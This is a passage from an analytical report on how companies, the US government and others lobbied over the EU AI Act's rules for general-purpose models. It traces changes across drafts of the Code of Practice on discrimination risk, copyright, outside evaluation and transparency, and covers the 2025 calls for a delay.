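The chairs explained that they had limited the list to risks specific to the capabilities of advanced models, and that other laws, such as the EU's data protection rules, dealt better with some of the rest. But specificity to those capabilities was already their first criterion for selecting risks in the second draft, and they had judged that discrimination met it. They changed their assessment between January and March 2025, after a round of comments in which at least two large companies had asked for this change. Other participants may have asked for it too, but the chairs did not identify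 them in their note.

The chairs also narrowed the description of manipulation risk, a change that attracted less attention. The earlier version mentioned "large-scale election interference" and distortions of public discourse. The new one focused on manipulating people into harmful decisions, with fraud as an example. Risks to democratic processes appeared only in the optional list.

Google and Microsoft also argued that the code's requirements "go beyond the scope of the AI Act", as Meta had in public. Whether they were right about discrimination depends on the Act's definition of systemic risk. Discrimination meets part of the definition because it can harm fundamental rights and, as the CV example shows, spread at scale. But the risk must also be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. Small and outdated models produce biased text too, so on a strict reading discrimination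 does not qualify.

CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), a paper from a digital-rights group, points to Recital 110, which mentions harmful bias and discrimination among the risks. Recitals, the explanatory passages at the start of an EU law, can't override its articles, but courts use them to interpret unclear ones. Lawmakers are also unlikely to have given an example that their own definition excluded. A second, practical argument against the strict reading is that organisations trust more capable models with more important decisions, so discrimination on a very large scale may depend on advanced capabilities even if bias itself does not.

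The chairs could therefore have kept discrimination on the mandatory list without exceeding the Act. They could probably also have left it off, since the Act has no fixed list of systemic risks that the code must name. The companies were wrong to present this choice as a matter of legal limits.

The final code partly returned to the broader approach. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues' *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) requires signatories always to assess a short list of specified risks, which does not include discrimination. They must also list other risks that could be systemic, based on broad types of risk in an appendix and on information such as reports of serious incidents, and then determine which of those risks are systemic. A company that knows its model discriminates widely would find it hard to leave discrimination out of this process.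 But the company still makes the first judgement itself, which had worried Dinah van der Geest of the free-expression group Article 19 when she read the third draft. "It will be left up to the model providers to decide," she told the campaign groups.

### Copyright checks on data from other companies

Developers collect some training data with their own web crawlers and get some from third parties. The first draft, as quoted by COMMUNIA (2024), would have required "a reasonable copyright due diligence" before a developer signed a contract for such data. The second draft set out what this involved:

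1. The developer would ask the supplier for assurances about the copyright status of the data and whether the supplier had lawful access to it.
2. It would check whether those assurances were plausible.
3. If they were insufficient, it would assess the dataset from its description and a random sample, without having to check every work.

BusinessEurope called copyright the "make or break" chapter in a paper submitted to the Swedish ministry responsible for AI policy. Google and Microsoft objected that the copyright measures would "reverse the burden of proof". Normally a rights holder who sues has to prove that somebody copied the work, whereas the drafts would have made developers collect evidence of their own compliance. That is a real difference, but checking a supplier is much less demanding than having to prove one's innocence in court, and the second draft required only "reasonable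 and proportionate" efforts.

Under the third draft, a developer had to "make reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information" only about whether the crawlers that collected the data had obeyed robots.txt, a file in which a website's owner can tell crawlers what not to copy. Developers would no longer have to ask about the copyright status of the data or lawful access to it. This loss matters more than the change from "due diligence" to "reasonable efforts", which Corporate Europe Observatory's study overstates, since the second draft contained both expressions. According to the study, the organisation Open Future warned that the third draft left the downloading of pirated books outside the code.

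The third draft still required developers to prohibit copyright-infringing uses of a model in their terms, unless they released it under an open-source licence. It also required reasonable efforts against infringing output, which the study also wrongly describes as a replacement for the ban. The commitment on models that reproduce their training material did become softer, changing from "best efforts" to prevent the problem to "reasonable efforts" to mitigate it.

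The drafters removed the check on third-party data altogether from the final code. COMMUNIA's *Our thoughts on the final version of the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) reports that the chair cited criticism from "all categories of stakeholders". Rights holders and developers may well have disliked the provision for opposite reasons. Copyright law still applies to such data, but a signatory no longer has to show the AI Office that it asked any questions about the data before using it.

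Developers had less success with the rules for their own crawlers, several of which became stricter between March and July:

- They must now comply with other suitable, widely accepted ways of opting out besides robots.txt. In the third draft they only had to make "best efforts", and COMMUNIA and the rights holders had both asked for more.
- They must exclude websites that courts or authorities recognise as persistent, large-scale infringers, where previously "reasonable efforts" were enough.
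- They must deal with complaints from rights holders diligently and within a reasonable time.
- They must have technical safeguards to prevent a model from reproducing protected training content in an infringing way.

Campaigners and AI developers sometimes objected to the same copyright proposals. The first draft would have required developers to ensure that products built on their models did not generate output too similar to protected works. COMMUNIA opposed this because it would in effect have required filters that could also block lawful quotation or parody, and the chairs dropped it in the second draft. AI companies had criticised the same idea, so anyone reading only their papers could easily have counted its removal as a victory for industry lobbying.

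### Outside evaluation before release

The first draft provided for independent experts to assess a model's systemic risks and the measures against them, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's summary, *European Commission publishes first draft of GPAI Code of Practice* (2024). The AI Office or other outside evaluators could carry out these assessments.

The chairs limited the requirement for outside assessment in the second draft. A developer would need outside assessors before release only if it couldn't show that a risk was no greater than with models already on the market, or if it lacked the expertise to assess the risk itself. In their note, the chairs wrote that providers had feared a "de facto pre-approval regime" and thought there were too few qualified evaluators. Other participants had insisted on mandatory testing. In this case, the chairs' own account links companies' objections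 to a change in the text.

But the third draft required outside assessment of every systemic risk a developer had identified, unless the model was at least as safe as one already on the market. To qualify for that exception, a developer had to show, among other things, that its model scored no higher than the older one on tests of dangerous capabilities. A company releasing its most powerful model yet could rarely do that. A developer that couldn't find a qualified assessor could go ahead without one, but had to allow for the added uncertainty when deciding whether the risk was acceptable.

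The companies got concessions. The rule would start only in November 2025, and they could turn down assessors who refused to protect trade secrets. For research after release, the chairs replaced "non-restrictive access" with access through a programming interface, under criteria that each company would publish. The chairs also added free credits for researchers and access to versions of a model without some of its safety measures, which are more useful for finding dangerous capabilities.

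Between the second and third drafts, the chairs tripled how long companies must keep records under the rules on serious incidents, to 36 months, because participants had found 12 months too short. Corporate Europe Observatory writes that "obligations changed to encouragements" between these drafts, but this describes the rules on serious incidents and evaluation poorly.

The final code kept outside evaluation as the default. The encyclopedia entry *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes two exemptions, one for models that are similarly safe and one for developers that can't find a qualified evaluator. Developers that sign the code's safety chapter accept outside evaluation, which the Act doesn't expressly require. In 2023, Microsoft had wanted even Parliament's mention of independent experts removed.

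### What developers have to publish

The code's safety rules center on two documents. A framework describes how a company manages systemic risks in general, and a model report describes how it assessed and reduced the risks of a particular model. The second draft would have required signatories to publish both, or similar documents, after removing dangerous details and sensitive commercial information.

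The third draft required developers to publish their reports only "where necessary to effectively enable assessment and mitigation of systemic risks". The chairs wrote that this change was meant "to better align with the AI Act", although they noted that publication was already common in the industry. The companies' legal argument is stronger on publication than on discrimination, because Article 55 requires developers to report serious incidents to the authorities but does not mention publishing anything. The final code keeps the "where necessary" condition and accepts summarised versions. A company that thinks publication is unnecessary can share its report with the AI Office alone, unless the Office disagrees.

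In its comment *EU AI Act* (2025), Hugging Face, which hosts many open models, criticised the third draft for "diminishing transparency requirements overall" and thought smaller organisations would suffer. Smaller organisations depend on what larger developers disclose, while a large developer may think that disclosing the same information helps its competitors.

The chairs also cut back what companies must publish about copyright. The second draft committed signatories to publishing a summary of their copyright policy and the names of their crawlers. The third only "encouraged" them to publish the summary and let them choose how to inform rights holders about crawlers. COMMUNIA wrote that the final version abandoned "all public disclosure commitments". That is true of the policy summary, but the final text does commit signatories to "making public such information" about crawlers and to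 notifying rights holders of updates.

An author can therefore find out which crawlers to block, but not whether a developer has already trained a model on a particular book. Nina George of the European Writers' Council told the campaign groups that without "full title-by-title transparency" authors could not file complaints or check whether developers had respected their opt-outs.

### Access to the drafters

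The April 2025 study by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl largely concerns who could talk to the chairs. Model providers had dedicated workshops with them. Fifteen American companies, including Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and OpenAI, made up nearly half of the reported invitation list. The other 350 or so organisations took part in working groups and large plenary meetings, where they submitted questions in advance through an online tool and voted on which the organisers should answer. According to van der Geest, they could not comment in writing during a meeting and could respond to speakers only with emojis.

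Participants also told the researchers that they never received the minutes they had been promised from the provider workshops. Some had to apply to speak about a document before they had seen it. Civil society organisations got their own workshop on 24 March 2025, after the third draft. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, was grateful for it but acknowledged in its *Feedback to third draft of the AI Act's Code of Practice* that there was by then only limited scope for substantial changes. Reporters Without Borders walked out of the process. Others stayed, even though their presence helped to legitimise it, because they feared the text would get worse without them.

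Google, by contrast, complained to the Commission in January 2025 that developers were "heavily outweighed by other stakeholders". Other stakeholders did outnumber developers, but most of the organisations taking part could not question a chair directly.

The Commission rejected the study's conclusion. Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that no one had received "structural favouring" and that all participants had the same opportunity to engage "through the same channels", Kroet reported in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*. His claim is hard to reconcile with the provider workshops, which the chairs listed among the main features of the process. The Commission could have defended those workshops more openly as a way for drafters to learn whether a measure was workable. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain told the researchers that the arrangement "could be seen as a compromise",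 because the Act did not require the AI Office to involve civil society.

Several interviewees were anonymous, and most of those quoted came from organisations that wanted a stricter code. Their account of the meetings is detailed and consistent with the official description of the workshops. They were less likely to know why the chairs changed a provision, and the study quotes none of the 13 experts.

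### The consultants' clients

The AI Office also had help from outside contractors. It hired a consortium of the French consultancy Wavestone, the Italian consultancy Intellera and the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank. Earlier reports had suggested that Wavestone had no developers of general-purpose models among its clients, but the campaign groups found commercial ties between all three contractors and such companies:

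- Microsoft had selected Wavestone in 2023 to help French companies adopt its Copilot assistant, and gave it a partner award in late 2024, when Wavestone was already working on the code.
- Accenture, which describes itself as a key partner of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, had bought Intellera in April 2024.
- CEPS had Apple, Amazon's cloud business, Google, Meta and Microsoft among its corporate members, who pay €15,000 to €30,000 a year and can contribute to its research priorities.

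EU financial rules require the Commission to reject a contractor whose conflicting interests could affect its impartiality. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management who has studied conflict-of-interest policies for the European Parliament, told the researchers that such ties do not automatically amount to a conflict. He considered them legal but possibly "problematic from a political, democratic or representative point of view". He thought the important questions were whether the contractors had declared their ties and whether the Commission had checked them.

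According to people who dealt with them, the contractors organised meetings, collected questions, and reviewed or summarised written comments for the drafters. Arranging a meeting gives a contractor little power over the text, but summarising hundreds of submissions could give it some, because a busy chair may read only the summary. The study has no example of a slanted summary. Wavestone declined to say what it had done for the AI Office, citing its customers' privacy, and the other two did not respond. *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025) reports that the two groups took the matter to the European Ombudsman, who examines complaints about EU institutions, in June 2025.

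### From the third draft to the final text

In March 2025, eight current and former members of the European Parliament told Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, of their "great concern" about the third draft. They objected that it left too much of the assessment of risks to fundamental rights to developers' discretion. They warned that the code might give away something lawmakers had negotiated for, though their view of what Parliament intended does not bind a court.

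The companies had a different source of influence, because the code needed signatures. Meta announced in February, months before the text was final, that it would not sign, and Google cast doubt on whether it would. The US Mission to the EU also sent a letter criticising the code. A civil society representative told the campaign groups that the code would be "a joke" without the big developers, and that the drafters therefore wanted to give those companies "enough to get them to sign".

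On 30 June 2025, Paul Nemitz and Amin Oueslati alleged in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that the Commission had given leading American companies bilateral meetings and "exclusive access to the latest version of the text". Nemitz had recently retired as a senior Commission official, and Oueslati worked on European AI policy at The Future Society, a non-profit. Both were well placed to hear of such access, but they published no supporting documents and did not name the companies. They argued that the Commission was in a stronger position than it seemed to think, because it could give the code general validity across the EU even if the companies refused to sign.

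The Commission denied that pressure had weakened the code. The trade association CCIA Europe complained that even the final version placed a disproportionate burden on providers. Neither statement helps much in judging the last four months, when the drafters published no further version for comment. If the companies did see the text early, they gained less from it than Nemitz and Oueslati feared. In those months the drafters dropped the check on third-party data, but they added most of the stricter rules on crawling and kept outside evaluation.

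## Pressure from the US government

US officials objected to the Act's rules for general-purpose models under both Joe Biden and Donald Trump. Biden's officials mostly suggested changes in private papers. Trump's administration asked the EU to pause the law and threatened tariffs over European digital rules, although in its published threats it named other laws. Many of the US officials' arguments resembled those of the companies, so it is hard to tell whether the officials were acting for the companies or simply agreed with them.

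### The non-paper of October 2022

The US government's *U.S. Non-Paper regarding the September 2022 Revisions* (2022) responded to a draft by the Czech presidency of the Council. According to Euractiv's *The US unofficial position on upcoming EU Artificial Intelligence rules*, the Biden administration sent the paper to selected officials in some EU capitals and to the Commission. Many of its ideas and much of its wording came from comments the administration had made in March.

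US officials wrote that applying the Act's risk-management duties to every provider of general-purpose AI would be "very burdensome, technically difficult and in some cases impossible", because a developer may not know how customers use its system. They wanted the Act to separate the developer's responsibilities from those of companies that turn the system into a high-risk product. They also asked the Council to delete two clauses on sharing information between providers if the clauses required developers to disclose trade secrets. Together, these changes could have left the maker of a CV-sorting tool, for example, with more responsibility and a weaker right to information about the underlying model.

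Companies had already made similar arguments. On 27 September, ten trade associations led by BSA had complained of "virtually impossible" obligations. But they wanted the Act to leave out general-purpose AI altogether, while the US government asked the Council to reconsider how it divided the duties. US officials also wanted a narrower definition of AI, in the spirit of the OECD's. AmCham EU, which lobbies for American companies in Brussels, backed aligning the definition with the OECD's in its *AI Act updated position* (2022), published in November.

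Schyns lists a "last-ditch push by the US Government" among the ways technology companies reduced their obligations. The overlap between the government's arguments and the companies' supports this, but much of the non-paper concerns the government's own interests. US officials warned that their agencies might stop sharing information with European partners if the Act could expose secret methods. They also asked for a say in the AI Board's work, and objected to "digital sovereignty" as a goal for technical standards because it might shut out American products.

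### Objections to Parliament's rules in 2023

On 21 March 2023, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2023) wrote to the three senior US officials and two EU commissioners who jointly chaired the Trade and Technology Council, a forum for transatlantic cooperation. Secretary of State Antony Blinken was among them. The Chamber opposed high-risk requirements for all general-purpose systems and urged lawmakers to return to the Commission's original focus on how AI is used. It also opposed giving regulators wide access to companies' source code.

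Blinken objected to several of Parliament's proposals on generative AI at a meeting with Commission officials in Sweden in late May, according to Bloomberg's *EU's AI policy will only benefit 'Big Tech', US warns*. The Chamber, a business group, had sent him a letter asking for help two months earlier. But the US government had taken a similar position five months before the letter, so the Chamber can't have given Blinken's officials the idea, though it may have persuaded them to treat the matter as more urgent.

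In August, the US government sent another non-paper with specific edits. Corporate Europe Observatory, citing Politico, reports that the US suggested experts who check foundation models "need only be 'sufficiently' independent". This would have weakened outside checks, because experts with some ties to a developer might have qualified. Microsoft went further in the same negotiations and asked for the references to independent experts to be removed.

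In autumn 2023, Bloomberg obtained a State Department analysis that it described as the most detailed American position on the law. US officials criticised "vague or undefined" terms and said that Parliament should focus on how people use models, not how developers build them. They predicted that compliance costs would favour large companies over small ones, discourage investment in European AI research and drive jobs elsewhere. On 29 September, around 15 associations, including BSA and CCIA, also asked lawmakers to concentrate on high-risk uses, according to Agence Europe's *Around fifteen associations call on EU not to impose overly stringent requirements* (2023).

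The State Department warned that the rules could give big companies an advantage, although those companies were lobbying against them. Both positions can be sincere, since a rule that costs Google money may cost a start-up more in proportion to its size. A person familiar with the State Department's comments told Bloomberg that the US had offered them in a spirit of cooperation and that some EU governments shared the concerns.

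The administration was also divided. Bloomberg reported that some American officials had begun to look more favourably on mandatory rules as experts warned of AI's possible harms. The administration probably did not represent only the companies' wishes, since Biden issued an order in October on reporting safety tests.

### Vance's speech and the tariff memorandum

Vice President JD Vance criticised European regulation at the AI Action Summit in Paris on 11 February 2025, warning that too much regulation "could kill a transformative industry". According to CBS News, he also said the administration would not accept foreign governments "tightening the screws" on American technology companies. In the passages quoted by CBS News and in Bloomberg Government's *Vance Warns Europe Against Over-Regulation of Emerging AI*, he names one law, the Digital Services Act, which governs online content. GZERO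 Media (2025) paraphrases him as also calling the AI Act onerous.

Ten days later, Trump signed the White House memorandum *Defending American Companies and Innovators From Overseas Extortion* (2025), which commits the administration to tariffs and other responses when foreign taxes, fines or rules place a "discriminatory" or "disproportionate" burden on American companies. The memorandum does not mention AI. It names several countries' digital services taxes, and its only instruction about the EU as a whole concerns free speech and content moderation. The accompanying fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Issues Directive to Prevent the Unfair Exploitation* (White House, 2025), says the administration will scrutinize the Digital Markets Act and the Digital Services Act.

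The memorandum is still broad enough for officials to use against the AI Act. It covers any regulation that could inhibit the growth of American companies and any practice that could force them to put their intellectual property at risk. A developer could argue that the Act's documentation duties force it to take that risk. The memorandum directed officials to review foreign practices and recommend a response, but it did not itself impose tariffs.

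The memorandum also ordered the US Trade Representative to set up a process for American businesses to report harmful foreign rules. The order is direct evidence that the administration invited companies to complain, but not that any company used the process against the AI Act.

Meta was open about wanting the government's help. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said at a Brussels event that month that the draft code of practice was "unworkable and infeasible". He added that the new administration was prepared to defend American technology companies, and said, "Obviously we're going to make sure that they understand what we experience." *Trump administration pressures Europe to ditch AI rulebook* (Volpicelli, Stolton and Nardelli) quoted his remarks two months later, by which time the US government had also opposed the code.

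### The April 2025 letter against the code

The US Mission to the EU wrote to the Commission and several European governments in April to oppose adopting the code in its current form, according to *US government strongly criticizes EU code of practice for AI models* (Bertuzzi and Whitford, 2025). Unlike the tariff memorandum, this letter dealt directly with the rules for general-purpose models. The US government wanted a more flexible and less prescriptive code that followed the Act more closely, protected trade secrets better and made clear how it related to EU copyright law.

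Bertuzzi, who had seen a detailed commentary, also reported in *How the US government wants to rewrite EU's code of practice* (2025) that the US had asked the EU to pause the Act's implementation, or at least fix the code. An unnamed person said in Bloomberg's *US pressures Europe to ditch AI rulebook* (2025) that the US wanted the entire phased rollout put on hold unless the EU addressed its concerns. The letter is not public, but the request is reasonably well established because two news organisations reported it and one of them had seen the commentary.

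Haeck (2025) noted in *EU sails past deadline to tame AI models amid vocal US opposition* that the letter echoed many complaints from American companies and lobbyists. In the letter, US officials objected that "several elements in the code are not found in the AI Act". Meta and Google had made the same objection, and *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, a paper in the German lobby register, had described some provisions as "beyond AI Act requirements". US officials may have taken the argument from the companies or reached it themselves by comparing the code with the Act. The experts drafting the code had already conceded part of the argument in March, when they reduced the duty to publish safety documents.

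The letter also came too late to explain the changes in the third draft. Fortune (2025) reported that European lawmakers already feared in March that the Commission would give way to American companies and the Trump administration. After April, the experts loosened some rules and tightened others.

An AI Office official told Euronews in May that American companies remained "very proactive" in the drafting and that their attitude had not changed under the new administration. The official had an interest in presenting the process as healthy, but the comment is a reason to doubt that the companies were leaving it to their government to oppose the rules.

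The Commission confirmed that it had received the letter. Agence Europe summarized its position in the headline *European Commission will not back down on implementation of Code of Practice*. The Commission then missed its 2 May deadline for the code, and CCIA blamed the delay on months of debate about proposals outside the Act's scope. When large technology companies pressed for a delay to the Act itself that summer, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier replied, "There is no stop the clock. There is no grace period", as the law firm Lewis Silkin (2025) reported.

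### Trade talks and American deregulation

In June 2025, the law firm DLA Piper predicted that the differences between American and European AI rules would come up in tariff talks and that international pressure for a pause would grow. Whatever American negotiators asked for, the rules for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August as planned.

The US could also influence European policy without making demands, a possibility that CEPA, an American think tank, called the "Washington effect". In January 2025, Trump revoked Biden's AI safety order and told agencies to avoid rules that might hold back innovation. Some European leaders feared that their companies would fall behind and called for a pause in the AI Act. A government's call for a pause doesn't by itself show whether it was acting on that fear or responding to an American threat. American deregulation also had limits, as the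 Senate voted 99 to 1 against a proposed ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws.

The EU postponed its high-risk rules in 2026, part of what the US had reportedly sought. But a news report reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre attributed the wider simplification drive to businesses' complaints about overlapping rules and to competition from American and Asian rivals. The American letter was therefore at most one of several pressures for the delay.

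### Before and after the 2026 midterms

Trump made a more specific tariff threat in July 2026, after the Commission fined Google under the Digital Markets Act. According to *Can Congress Narrow the Transatlantic Tech Divide?* (Echikson and Bologa, 2026), he called the penalties "highly discriminatory" and spoke of a trade investigation that could lead to tariffs unless the EU reversed the penalties. The dispute began less than two weeks before the Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models, although it did not concern the AI Act. Officials considering a first fine against an American developer would have good reason to expect a similar response.

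The administration also resisted international cooperation on AI safety. That autumn, France proposed a G7 agreement to coordinate safety evaluations of advanced models and share information about incidents, but Echikson and Bologa report that the US blocked it. France had led the opposition to binding rules for models in 2023, though sharing test results is a much smaller commitment.

The US meanwhile wanted to turn Pax Silica, its alliance on AI supply chains, into a wider economic security pact. Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026) reported that EU countries objected to vague definitions and saw risks to their freedom to regulate.

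European politicians were already calling for global rules before the US elections in November. *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026) reports that in an October debate, members of the European Parliament broadly supported working with the US and China on AI risks but disagreed about regulation at home. After Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November, the EU renewed its push for a global pact. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen saw a chance to discuss global AI governance with Congress, though she expected it to take time, according to Uuk's summary of a Financial Times report. Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen said the EU was also pursuing the matter through the G7, G20 and United Nations.

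Trump's own position had not softened. At talks with Chinese President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen later that month, he warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

Echikson and Bologa think AI safety could bring the US and the EU closer, because Democratic leaders are working on safety rules and some Republicans have joined them. If Congress passed duties similar to Europe's, American officials would find it harder to argue that the AI Act puts an unusual burden on their companies. But Trump can veto such a law, and he keeps his main powers over trade and foreign policy whichever party controls Congress.

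## The 2025 open letters asking for a two-year delay

In June and July 2025, European companies published open letters asking the EU to pause the Act, while the US government was privately pressing for the same thing. The letters are good evidence of what the companies were willing to ask for publicly, but weaker evidence of what each one wanted, because dozens of executives had to agree on one text.

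### The letter of 3 July

The best-known letter came from the EU AI Champions Initiative, a coalition of European companies. It appeared on 3 July, 30 days before the duties for general-purpose models began. The signatories wrote to Commission President Ursula von der Leyen, vice-presidents Henna Virkkunen and Stéphane Séjourné, and Valdis Dombrovskis, the commissioner responsible for simplification.

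The open letter on the EU AI Champions Initiative's website asks for a two-year "clock-stop" on the Act "before key obligations enter into force". The delay would have covered the general-purpose rules, due in August 2025, and the high-risk rules, due a year later. The general-purpose rules would then not have applied to new models until August 2027.

The signatories argued that "unclear, overlapping and increasingly complex EU regulations" endangered European AI companies and made it harder for other industries to use AI on the scale that global competition required. Their only specific reason for delaying the rules on general-purpose models was that the code of practice had not come out yet. They did not name any duty that developers would be unable to meet. They said they had "detailed proposals" but did not include them in the letter.

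The code was only a week away, so its lateness can't explain the request for a two-year delay. The signatories also wanted the EU to use that time to rewrite the rules, and they wrote that this "further simplification of the new rules" should cover general-purpose models.

### Counting and sorting the signatories

News reports disagree about how many people signed. The Financial Times reported that the heads of 44 companies had signed, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). AFP's *European companies urge EU to delay AI rules* (2025) put the number at 46 executives, and Quinn's *Tech Leaders Call to ‘Stop the Clock’ on EU AI Act* put it at 49. The list in RCR Wireless' *Major European enterprises urge EU to ‘stop the clock’ on AI Act* has 50 names, and the one on the initiative's website now has 58.

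The list of signatories evidently grew after publication, and some reporters counted associations while others counted only companies. The shorter list has 50 names, made up of 46 companies, three associations and the initiative itself. The longer list has 52 companies and six other bodies.

Very few of these companies develop general-purpose models. Mistral is the only one known for building large language models from scratch. Black Forest Labs makes image generators, which can also count as general-purpose under the Commission's guidelines, and ElevenLabs makes speech models, which are a borderline case. Photoroom and Freepik have also trained image models, though perhaps not with enough computation to qualify. Even counting all five, only about one company in ten might have had duties as a developer.

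Most of the other signatories build products on general-purpose models or use them. Langdock and Parloa sell AI tools to businesses. Airbus, Lufthansa, the supermarket chain Carrefour, the sugar producer Südzucker and the puzzle maker Ravensburger could all be deployers of high-risk systems, for example if they use AI to sort job applications. Postponing the rules on models would not have removed any of these companies' own duties, and it would have delayed the information that developers must give to companies building on their models.

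One signatory did explain its reasons. Hugo Weber of Mirakl, a French company that makes software for online marketplaces, said the company was "comfortable with 90% of the AI Act", according to Sifted's *Mistral, Black Forest Labs join calls to pause AI Act* (2025). He had two main objections. Nobody could tell him how much a company must change an AI system before it becomes the provider instead of the deployer, and he expected regulators in 27 countries to interpret the law differently.

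Both are reasonable complaints, but they mostly concern the rules for AI systems. The Commission alone enforces the rules for general-purpose models, so 27 national interpretations are not a problem there. Weber's third point did concern models. He said European companies would lose access to the latest technology if American developers withdrew from the EU because of the rules. If the threat to leave is serious, it gives a company that only uses models a reason to want lighter rules for their developers. OpenAI made such a threat in 2023 and dropped it within two days.

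### Companies that stayed out

No large American developer is on the list of signatories, and neither is Aleph Alpha. The heads of Siemens and Renault, who signed the 2023 company letter, are also missing. Kroet's *Europe's top CEOs call for Commission to slow down on AI Act* names Siemens as a signatory, but the company on the list is Siemens Energy, a separate business. The Decoder's *No grace period, no pause* (2025) reports that SAP and Spotify belonged to the initiative but did not sign.

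Techzine's *CEOs of Siemens and SAP* reported that Siemens chief executive Roland Busch refused to sign a letter asking for delay because he thought the proposal did not go far enough. He and SAP's chief executive, Christian Klein, wanted the EU to revise the legislation. They were particularly concerned about rules on access to data, which Klein considered a bigger obstacle in Europe than a shortage of computing infrastructure.

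It is unclear which letter Busch turned down. Reuters' *Siemens And SAP Chiefs Slam EU AI Laws For Hampering Innovation* (2025) describes it as one signed by Alphabet and Meta, but neither company is on the initiative's list. Reuters may have merged two campaigns. Its earlier *Explainer-Will the EU delay enforcing its AI Act?* (2025) said more carefully that "groups representing" the American companies wanted a delay, as did European companies such as Mistral and ASML.

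The initiative claims more than 110 supporting organisations on its website, so at most about half of them signed. Some of the rest may have disagreed with the request, and others may not have had time to get approval to sign.

### General Catalyst's part

General Catalyst, an American venture capital firm that has invested in Mistral, leads the initiative. The firm brought the companies together and launched the initiative at the Paris AI summit in February 2025, alongside its own report on how Europe could compete in AI. Jeannette zu Fürstenberg, who runs the firm's European business, signed the July letter on the initiative's behalf. She had also helped start the 2023 letter.

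The signatories accurately described themselves as "leaders of European companies", but their organiser, General Catalyst, was an American investor with a stake in Mistral, the signatory most affected by the rules for general-purpose models. General Catalyst therefore had an obvious financial interest in lighter duties for Mistral. That doesn't mean it misled anyone, since the initiative's website states its leading role. Nor does it mean that the heads of Airbus and BNP Paribas signed on its behalf, as large manufacturers and banks had their own reasons to want more time for the high-risk rules. But the coalition meant that a request that mattered most to a few developers reached Brussels with the names of some of Europe's biggest employers on it.

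Arthur Mensch signed for Mistral, although he had said in March that the Act was workable and that Europe had bigger problems. Caroli and Uuk (2025), in *EU Rules for General Purpose AI Model Developers Are Ready*, cite this as a sign that the campaign had moved from dialogue into "the realm of propaganda". Mensch's earlier statement makes it harder to believe that Mistral urgently needed a two-year pause, though it doesn't strictly conflict with the request for one, since a company can think a law workable and still prefer to have it later.

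### The founders' letter and the trade associations

A group of start-up founders and investors had published their own letter three days before the initiative's. Sifted's *Startups and VCs call on EU to pause AI Act rollout* (2025) reports that Johannes Schildt, founder of the Swedish health company Kry, began drafting it after Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, called for a pause. Caroli and Uuk count 33 signatories. The signatories included people from the app-generation company Lovable, the AI video company Synthesia and the investment firm 20VC. The Dutch mapping company TomTom is among the supporters of both letters.

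The founders wanted a pause until the rules were clear, and did not ask for a fixed number of years. They focused on the unfinished code and wrote that companies "cannot comply with rules that don't yet exist in workable form". Julia Elf, who had founded a new company with Schildt, told Sifted that large companies could afford lawyers and compliance staff while start-ups could not. She feared this would reduce innovation and increase concentration.

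Most start-ups would never train a model large enough to come under the general-purpose rules. But a company that had adapted somebody else's model had reason to be unsure whether they applied to it, because the Commission did not publish its guidelines on when such a company becomes a provider until 18 July, after both letters.

CCIA Europe, whose members include Apple, Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, had called for a "bold 'stop-the-clock' intervention" on 26 June, as EU leaders met in Brussels. It wanted the pause to cover general-purpose models and last until the missing standards and guidance were ready. The US Chamber of Commerce had backed a delay on 6 June in a statement by Helzer and Torres (2025), who wrote that the Act's demands were "already penalizing developers and small businesses".

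The European Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, asked for less. Its undated joint letter, *Help Europe Lead in AI*, asked to postpone the high-risk duties until at least August 2027, and no earlier than six months after the standards and other tools were ready. It did not ask to postpone the duties on general-purpose models. Some of those duties benefit small companies that build on the models.

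### Governments that raised a delay

The idea of a delay reached EU ministers before either open letter. Poland, which then held the Council's rotating presidency, had invited 13 industry groups, including AmCham EU, BusinessEurope and DigitalEurope, to an April round table on simplifying digital rules. The guest list in the Council of the EU's *Outcomes of the discussions on simplification activities in the digital field* (2025) includes no consumer or digital-rights organisation. The presidency prepared that note for a ministers' meeting on 6 June. It summarises ideas from "stakeholders", including postponing laws such as the AI Act if standards and other compliance tools were not available.

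The note is unusually direct evidence that a demand from outside government reached the Council's agenda, but it does not identify who made the suggestion. The EU had also postponed rules on companies' sustainability reporting a few months earlier, so officials could have thought of a delay without lobbyists.

Poland's own position was more cautious than the note might suggest. Its deputy digital minister, Dariusz Standerski, told Bertuzzi that a pause for general-purpose models should be possible only if the code was late, and warned against an unconditional one (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU AI models rules should be delayed if code not ready*). He also recognised that a postponement might encourage companies to slow their work on the standards.

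At the June meeting, the Czech deputy minister Jan Kavalírek proposed a two-year delay to the parts of the Act that did not yet apply. The initiative asked for a delay of the same length a month later. Germany was open to later deadlines because the standards were delayed. Denmark's Caroline Stage Olsen wanted a moratorium on new digital rules in general, according to heise's *AI Regulation*. Spain resisted. Its minister, Oscar López, said, "It's not about stopping any clock, it's about synchronizing our clocks", according to Andrews's *Support for AI Act pause grows but parameters still unclear*.

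Kristersson then became the first head of government to call for a pause, according to Privacy Daily's *Sweden Confirms Push for AI Act Pause; EC Hints at Simplifying Measure* (2025). He called it "confusing" that the Act would apply before common standards existed, and in July he asked von der Leyen for a grace period. The governments were still divided in September, when Denmark, which then held the presidency, asked them whether the late standards justified a pause.

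| Who asked, 2025 | Would it cover general-purpose models? | For how long? |
|---|---|---|
| Czech government, 6 June | Yes, by Andrews's account | Two years |
| Polish deputy minister, 11 June | Only if the code was late | Until the code was ready |
| CCIA Europe, 26 June | Yes | Until standards and guidance were ready |
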